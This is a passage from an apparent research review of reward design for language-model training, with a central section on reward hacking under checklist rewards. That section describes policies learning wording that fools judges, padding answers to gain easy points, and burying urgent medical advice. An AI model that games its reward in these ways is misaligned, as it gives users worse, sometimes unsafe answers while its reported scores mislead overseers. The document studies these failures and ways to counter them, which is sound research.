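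Training on the revision introduces a bias, because the model wrote it with a critique that it won't have later. The exact correction multiplies the update by the revision's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. If each word is 1% less likely without the critique, a 300-word revision is about 20 times less likely. These ratios vary so much between revisions that training becomes unstable. Song's team left the correction out and got better results, despite the bias.

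The team's other method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer. A failed attempt normally earns a reward of zero, but a 50-word critique gives the model 50 words to predict, and predicting them well requires some idea of what went wrong. Both methods beat GRPO on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

### Learning from its own second thoughts

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use feedback without writing a revision at all. The model answers a question and receives feedback. It then goes back over its original answer with the feedback in view and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. Training moves the model without feedback towards these new probabilities. The advantage of each token is

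$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the model gave "denser" a probability of 0.6 when it wrote its answer about ice. After it reads "ice is less dense than water", the probability falls to 0.03, so the word's advantage is $\log(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3.0. The words of the joke are about as likely as before, so their advantages are close to zero. GRPO would give every word in the answer the same advantage.

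Of the 2026 comparisons, this one most favours text feedback. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% after self-distillation and 41.2% after an improved version of GRPO. Self-distillation also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback consisted of error messages, such as a note that line 73 had divided by zero, and failed tests.

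But the comparison changed the training algorithm as well as the feedback, and the algorithm helps even without richer feedback. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues gave both methods only a score for each attempt. Self-distillation used a successful attempt as feedback on a failed attempt at the same question. The next table shows each method's best accuracy within five hours of training.

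| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, self-distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons, but GRPO did better on biology with both models, and most of self-distillation's average lead comes from Olmo3 on chemistry. Some of the gain on programming problems could therefore come from using pass-or-fail results more efficiently, rather than from the error messages.

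The method also depends on the model understanding the feedback, and its advantage on programming problems grew with model size. Results for agents, which act over many steps, have been weaker. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest improvements from self-distillation alone and argues that models should also learn to predict the feedback, much as they do in Song's second method.

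The text in these experiments came from programs and other models. The results show that text can train a policy better than a score does, but people's critiques may contain more noise and less usable detail. Unlike a compiler, a person may be vague, rush, or object to a correct answer because of its tone.

### When coarse feedback does as well

Detailed feedback can be worse than an overall rating if it describes the wrong qualities. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict these ratings directly. Another predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the verbs in the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum to predict the rating.

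The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the attribute model did, even when both learned from the same number of images. When each model selected images from a fresh set, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the other 49.5% of the time.

The attributes may be the problem, since other AI models had scored them and nobody knew whether people cared about them. The researchers therefore ran a second test with an artificial definition of a good image, based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those three attributes did better than one that learned only the final verdict. Adding other attributes helped little further, and a model given only irrelevant attributes did much worse.

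The attribute model's design increased this risk because the model had to base its rating entirely on the attributes. SMORM avoids this by learning an overall score directly alongside the attributes.

Detailed labels also took longer to collect here. People took 53 seconds on average to say which of two images they preferred overall. Answering separate questions about eight attributes would take 186 seconds, about three and a half times as long. Error labels on long answers had saved workers some reading, but there was little such time to save with images, which take only a moment to look at.

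*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of feedback in ten simulated environments, most of which involved robots learning to move. It used the environments' true rewards to simulate six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that gave a value to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Each type had about 10,000 examples.

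Several types of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two kinds of description generally did best, and they still worked well when the researchers added errors, which did more harm to ratings and comparisons. But 10,000 examples of some types would take people more effort than 10,000 of others. The simulated descriptions gave the average true reward for a group of situations, which a person could rarely state so precisely. Demonstrating a movement also takes far longer than choosing between two.

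Using all six types of feedback together was not reliably better than using one. When Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, a simulated running robot did as well as it did with the best single type, but a walking robot did no better than it did with the average single type. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better than all six.

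## How trained models exploit checklist rewards

A checklist looks harder to game than a single score because a policy has to satisfy the judge on many separate points. Suppose a judge wrongly credits one unmet criterion in ten, at random. With a single criterion, an answer that fails it has a 10% chance of full marks. With 30 criteria, an answer that meets none has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting even a third of the marks.

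Once a policy in training finds wording that makes the judge wrongly mark a criterion as met, it can use that wording in every answer, so the errors no longer depend on chance. Generic criteria such as "well organised" appear on many checklists, so the same wording can raise scores on many of them.

A checklist reward can fail in at least three ways. In the ice example, the judge might mark "says that ice is less dense than water" as met when an answer only mentions density. The checklist might have no criterion against false statements, so an answer could get density right and include made-up facts about icebergs without losing points. Or an answer could get density wrong and recover the lost points with tidy headings, a friendly tone and a mention of frozen ponds.

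### Judges that credit what isn't there

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tracked judge errors during training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, they trained one policy with a weak, cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same checklists but did not affect training.

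Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies two and four times as large showed about the same rise in medicine with the weak judge.

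The exploitation rate can rise even when answers aren't getting worse, because errors make up a larger share of newly credited criteria as real improvements run out, and a borderline criterion that the judge credits on and off can count more than once. An outside test is more informative. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. So training with the weak judge improved the model overall, but the last 250 steps made it worse while the judge's own score kept rising.

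The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, while the weak judge scored about 75. The strong judge scored 80, as good as the panel, so some of the errors the panel found in the strong judge's verdicts may be the panel's own.

The team sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted only part of what a criterion required. For example, it might credit an answer for saying that ice is less dense than water when the criterion also required an explanation. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as "ice is lighter" for "ice is less dense than water". The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same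 proportions for both.

Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 responses from training that the judge had marked as correct and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the points it had given the intact responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the checklist requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The judge gives the model the point for saying only that guidelines vary by region.

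### What the checklist leaves out

A judge can apply a checklist correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7.

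| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to include more, and its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The checklists encourage this because criteria that require something to be present, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carry 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carry only 8.6%, perhaps because it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes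 describes the same kind of trade, in which a system gives up an unrewarded quality to gain a little more of a rewarded one.

However, the judges without a checklist were told to rate conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to false claims, and to put a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they penalise what the checklists encourage, so judges with other instructions might have found a smaller reversal.

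Overall quality also fell less with a stronger training judge. By one panel member's ratings, it fell by 0.95 points in medicine with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. The evidence that presence criteria caused the decline is only correlational, because the team never trained a policy on more balanced checklists.

### When easy points replace the vital one

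*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way the points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, most with checklists of 20 to 30 criteria, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. They assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

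Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care in a mass of text.

In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, regardless of the rest of the answer. A reminder to give the baby fluids can add as much as the right decision about whether the baby needs a hospital, and it is far easier to include. Before training the model, the researchers confirmed this incentive by editing its answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also shows the changes under two alternative rewards, which group the criteria.

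| Edit to the answer | Criteria summed | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the two effects simply add, an answer that leaves out the key advice but names one extra item would score about six points higher under summed criteria.

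The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only when every criterion in it holds:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. Suppose a checklist has six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three. In one group, the policy meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, all independently. Raising the hard criterion's rate to 30% would add 4.1 points out of 100 to the expected reward, while raising an easy criterion's rate to 100% would add 0.9. If each criterion were scored separately and the scores summed, either change would add 1.7 points. Grouping therefore gives a much stronger incentive to improve on criteria the policy usually fails.

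Each group also has a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. A language model writes the groups as short paragraphs before training starts, and the judge gives one verdict on each paragraph.

The next table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward. Each figure is an average over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

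| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria summed, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria summed, critical ones weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

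ProRubric beat the summed criteria on both measures but remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points from different groups still add up, so a policy can make up for failing one group by scoring well on others. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric were also still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric did slow the decline in appropriateness. In a repeat of the experiment, 50 steps of training with summed criteria lowered it from 55.8 to 35.9, while with ProRubric it was still 50.3.

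Answer length alone doesn't explain the collapse in appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only one point. When strong enough, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness, but the policy then learned very little. A moderate penalty worked better with ProRubric (48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage) than with summed criteria (27.9 and 27.7).

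Training on summed criteria lowered scores under all three judges, but the size of the drop varied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65), though the gap is wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores but also ranked the untrained model first (33.7), followed by ProRubric (20.3) and summed criteria (14.4). Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, summed criteria lost only 8 points, compared with 28 under DeepSeek.

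The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six by checklist score. This gave 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than training with any of these rewards, and coverage about equal to ProRubric's. The checklists evidently contained useful information about good medical answers, and the problem came from optimizing against them. However, imitation lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a science exam by 12 points.

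### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what checklists omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the points. The second study's experiments allow a comparison of the two explanations.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, and having the judge read the whole checklist and give one grade raised it to 36.7. Omissions from the checklist can't explain those gains, because the criteria stayed the same. But keeping the sum and adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, also raised appropriateness, to 34.2. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric's groups gave 43.1, and combining it with the single grade gave 44.1. Training had lowered appropriateness by 28 points, so each change alone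 recovered between 8 and 11 of them, and two together recovered 17 or 18. Summing the scores and leaving out criteria both seem to have contributed to the drop, about equally in this experiment.

Both tests are confounded. The added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, and it carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, so it was a bigger change than adding one ordinary item. Grouping changes the judge's task as well as the arithmetic, because the judge gives a joint verdict on several criteria and may be stricter or more careful when it does so. To isolate the arithmetic, researchers would have to collect separate verdicts and multiply them afterwards, which none of these controls did.

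Judge errors probably also account for some of the loss. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answer while DeepSeek failed it. After training with summed criteria, this share rose to about 45%.

The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, about the same as the strict version and the single overall grade. None of the better versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade. These results are some evidence against the idea that many separate scores are harder to game, since the criteria helped most when the judge used them to reach a broader verdict.

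### Where checklist training did not backfire

Medicine was the worst of the four subjects ProRubric tested. The researchers scored answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer deals with the main request first and leaves out material that doesn't help. They also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a checklist. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on summed criteria.

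| Subject | Change in appropriateness, criteria summed | Change, ProRubric | Untrained preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved on every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy despite its lower appropriateness. In science, training made answers more thorough but less focused. The judges reached opposite verdicts on whether the extra material was worth the length, with DeepSeek judging that it was and GPT-5.6-luna that it was not, so whether training made these answers worse depends on what the reader wants. Training on summed criteria raised the model's average score on seven standard benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and ProRubric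 raised it to 46.9.

Part of the difference between subjects may come from how easily a policy can earn points. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned 32% as much as adding substance. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and there was no detectable gain in writing or science. This would explain why medicine did worst, but not why science declined while writing improved. The researchers do not settle why writing improved.

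Checklists also worked reasonably well for general chat. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 2,000 real chatbot requests, using the share of criteria met as the reward. All three improved on length-corrected AlpacaEval and style-corrected Arena-Hard, even when a language model wrote the checklists straight from the request. The gains were small. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 28.9% to 30.2% on the first test and from 53.5% to 54.1% on the second. These rewards were plain sums too, so adding up criteria doesn't always lead to a collapse. This may be because short checklists offer fewer easy points, and these averaged fewer than five criteria on one of the team's tests.

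The team's main contribution is a way to repair checklists before training. One language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For example, the answer "Paris, which is in Asia" passes a checklist that requires only the correct capital of France. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the checklist to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

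With the repaired checklists, Qwen2.5-7B reached 33.6% and 56.6% on the two tests. The repairs also raised the checklists' accuracy in picking the preferred of two answers, from 70.1% to 77.1%. Accuracy rose only to 71.7% when a model was asked to describe possible flaws without writing a flawed answer, so building the exploit and checking that it works seems to help.

### Changing the checklist during training

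A policy that has learned to exploit a fixed checklist gets the same reward for the exploit at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades the whole checklist in one call, so the change requires no additional judge calls.

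On average, dropout doesn't change how the reward ranks answers. It only adds noise, but it adds more to some answers' rewards than to others'. Suppose one answer beats the rest of its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second does so only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established explanation.

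Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, supplied a gold score. Without dropout, the largest model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then every science response reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. The table gives average gold scores between steps 400 and 600.

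| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains look substantial, but the medical gains may be noise. The team repeated only one of these dropout settings, 50% dropout for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. The second run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout.

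Removing too many criteria hurt performance. In medicine, 60% dropout scored slightly below no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most also hurt performance, perhaps because it concentrates the reward on whatever the policy is currently learning to exploit.

Dropout works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. With three copies of a requirement and 50% dropout, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. In the runs they compared, this scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately.

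Stopping training early would have worked better than dropout. Without dropout, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5, ten points above its later average with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the checklist, let it write an answer, and then measure how likely the policy is to write the same answer without the checklist. As the policy learns what the checklists require, the answer's probabilities with and without the checklist move closer together. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The method works because even the untrained model writes answers that meet the checklist's standards well when it can read them. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the checklist and 0.25 without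 it, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the checklist above 0.38.

Other methods update the checklist as the policy changes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes DR Tulu, which adds criteria against new exploits as they appear in training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes OnlineRubrics, which keeps adding criteria that an outside language model proposes during training. Both methods can fill gaps in a checklist, but neither stops a judge from crediting content that is missing from a response, and summing more criteria may give the policy more easy points.

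Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric combines revising the criteria with stricter judging. The judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Between training stages, the system rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. It accepts a new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a panel of reference judges.

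With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed checklist. Keeping the checklist's wording and weights fixed lowered the score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, scored 13.3 without an adaptive checklist, but MetaRubric beat it with the two other models tested.

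Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh copy of the model on the final revised checklists, and it scored 9.0, lower than the model trained on the original checklists. They suggest that criteria work best when they address the mistakes a model is making at the time, so a checklist that suits the end of training may work poorly at the start. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

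## Brain recordings as feedback

Checklists and judges can only reward what somebody thought to write down. A recording of a rater's brain might also contain reactions that nobody listed, which is part of why Robert Long proposed in 2021 that such recordings be added to human feedback. Researchers have since tried versions of this with robots, games, text, images, driving and music. Most experiments are small, and nearly all reduce the recording to a single judgement of good or bad.

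### From electrodes to a reward

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, train a simulated robot arm using EEG. Their method relies on the error-related potential, a brief change in EEG after a person notices an error, whether their own or a machine's. People produce this signal involuntarily, so nobody has to ask them for a judgment.

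For the first step, recording brain activity, the team used a public dataset of 12 people watching a real robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. Each person wore 32 scalp electrodes that took 1,000 readings a second.

The next step is to clean the recording, because blinks, jaw movements and mains electricity all produce voltages that can swamp those from the brain. Kim and colleagues kept only the slow part of the signal, between 1 and 20 cycles per second.

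The decoder then needs calibrating against known labels. The team cut the recordings into two-second windows, labelled each by whether the robot had made an error, and trained a small neural network to tell the two kinds apart. They tested the network on each person after training it on the other 11. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some.

Finally, the decoder's output becomes a reward. If $p$ is the probability that a window contains an error response, the reward is

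$$r = 1 - p$$

A move earns 0.2 if the decoder estimates an 80% chance that it looks wrong, and 0.9 if the estimate is 10%. The team added this reward to the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

Calibration limits what such a system can learn. This decoder learned to recognise responses to events that researchers had labelled as errors. If the labels are button presses, the decoder learns to predict button presses. A decoder for embarrassment would need recordings of moments that someone had already labelled as embarrassing.

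### What the instruments can pick up

The main recording methods differ in how precisely they show when and where something happened.

| Method | What it measures | Timing | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Milliseconds | A blurred mixture, mostly from the brain's outer layer |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen, using light | Delayed by 5 to 7 seconds | The outer brain beneath the sensors |
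| fMRI | Blood oxygen, using a magnetic scanner | An image every second or two, also delayed | The whole brain, in small blocks |
| Implants | Firing of individual neurons | Milliseconds | Only the neurons near the electrodes |

Someone reading four words a second will read 20 to 28 words before fNIRS registers a reaction to the first, so a response to a false statement may show up a sentence or two later. EEG is fast enough to link a reaction to a particular word, but it can't reliably show where in the brain the reaction occurred.

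The insula and the amygdala, two of the regions Byrnes had in mind, lie too deep for fNIRS and are hard to isolate with EEG. A scanner can image them, but it is impractical to have people rate thousands of chatbot answers inside one. Implants can reach deep areas, but surgeons place them for medical reasons. *Brain2Model Transfer* (Gallo Aquino, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 371 neurons from six people with epilepsy. Most were in the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, and none were in the insula or amygdala.

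### Robots and error signals

In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. One policy received a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions. A second received a dense reward, which also gave credit for staying close to an ideal path. The third received the sparse reward plus the decoded EEG.

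Over the last third of training, the policy with the dense reward completed the task 54% of the time, the one with EEG feedback completed it 39% of the time, and the one with the sparse reward never completed it. At first glance, the EEG result is good for a decoder that is often wrong.

However, the 12 people never saw this arm. The simulation replayed EEG recorded while they watched a different robot. These recordings can carry information about the simulated arm only if the simulation first classifies a move as wrong, then plays a recording of someone watching an error. In that case, the reward is a noisy copy of a rule the programmers already had. The experiment would show that a policy can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but not that people's reactions contain information missing from that rule.

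In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) write that the recordings were "streamed sequentially". If that means in their original order, the reward had no connection to what the arm was doing. A run with shuffled recordings would have settled this, but neither experiment compared its results with one.

The follow-up tested how much weight to give the EEG. It also trained for longer and changed the reward to $0.5 - p$, which is negative when an error is likely.

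| Weight on EEG | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| None (sparse reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious to finish. This is plausible, but Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports that in the first experiment a weight of 0.7 worked best of the three tried. Success rates also had standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points within each setting, so the ranking of the weights may be partly due to chance.

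### Judging a game player from blood oxygen

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (*Mapping fNIRS Signals to Agent Performance*, 2025) recorded brain activity in 25 people using an fNIRS headband over the forehead. Participants watched an AI agent move a block with a robot arm, land a spacecraft or play Flappy Bird, and in other sessions they controlled the agent themselves. The researchers deliberately made some of the watched agents fail. In the spacecraft task, a good agent landed between two flags, a mediocre one landed outside them, and the worst crashed.

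The team then trained decoders to estimate the agent's performance from the fNIRS signal. They scored the decoders with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances the share of real cases a decoder catches against the share of its detections that are correct. The first two rows below give the team's reported figures for chance and for its main models. The last two rows average its results over the six combinations of task and session type.

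| Who the decoder was tested on | Two levels (good or not) | Three levels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| People it had learned from | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after some calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |

So the decoder failed on new people. Calibration used a fifth of each new person's data and brought the scores somewhat above chance.

Even the scores for familiar people may be too high. The decoder used windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started only a second or two apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data and usually had the same label. If some neighbours landed in the training data and others in the test data, the decoder could have scored well by matching overlapping data instead of detecting the person's reaction. Consistent with this, the team's models that predicted a continuous error score explained about 80% of its variation in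 familiar people but could not generalise to new ones.

The labels also came from the agent's behaviour, not the viewer's opinion of it. A viewer who missed a mistake or was distracted still counted as having watched a bad agent, and participants called some of the watching sessions boring. The three levels are points on one scale of performance, so they add detail without adding a second dimension. Santaniello and colleagues did not train an agent on the decoded signal, but describe doing so as the next step.

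### Preferences from people reading

For language models, the closest thing to Long's proposal is Harada and Oseki's experiment in *Cognitive Feedback* (2025). They used existing EEG and eye-tracking recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The eye-tracking showed which word each person was looking at, so the researchers could match the EEG to individual words.

They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive sentence in each pair as better. They then trained a decoder built on the language model Llama 3 to pick the positive sentence. Its accuracy depended on what other input it received with the text.

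| Input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

EEG therefore added two to four percentage points over the words alone. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write more positive film reviews. On a matched set of 506 pairs, the resulting model did about as well as, or slightly better than, one trained on human sentiment ratings.

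The policy also did about as well as one trained on the text-only decoder, which is the comparison that tests whether EEG helped. The language model could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so most of the training signal didn't require brain recordings. The correct answers were the sentences' published sentiment labels, so a reader who disliked a positive review because it was badly written would still have counted as preferring it.

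Training made the policy's text more cheerful but less sensible. Given the start of a scathing review, "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the players of a great team. This happened because training rewarded only positivity, so even a perfect decoder would have encouraged it.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to real preference data. Researchers recorded EEG from twenty-one people as they compared pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred, and they matched people's own choices better than AI-written labels did. But adding EEG to existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone. The researchers did not report training a policy with EEG.

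Real EEG consistently beat random noise in that study, which the researchers take as a sign that it may add something. This is weak evidence, because Harada and Oseki found that adding noise can lower a decoder's score by two to four points, so EEG could beat noise just by doing less damage. Developers need to know whether adding EEG works better than using none.

### Steering images without training

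Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report one of the more accurate decoders in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder, which was pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, predicted their answers correctly 80.7% of the time from 64 channels of EEG. A well-known network without that pretraining was correct 70.2% of the time.

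The researchers dropped any trial in which a person's two ratings of the same image disagreed, so the figure leaves out the hard cases. They also ended each window 0.3 seconds before the button press, to keep the decoder from detecting the hand getting ready to move. That precaution is sensible, but it means they rely on the button press to choose the window. Zhang and colleagues want to help people who can't speak or move, and they would need another way to find the right moment for those people.

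The team then used the decoder to control an image generator. When the decoder classified a viewer as unsatisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator made a new image. The share of images that satisfied viewers rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL. In this process, the EEG only determined when to stop, and no model was trained on it.

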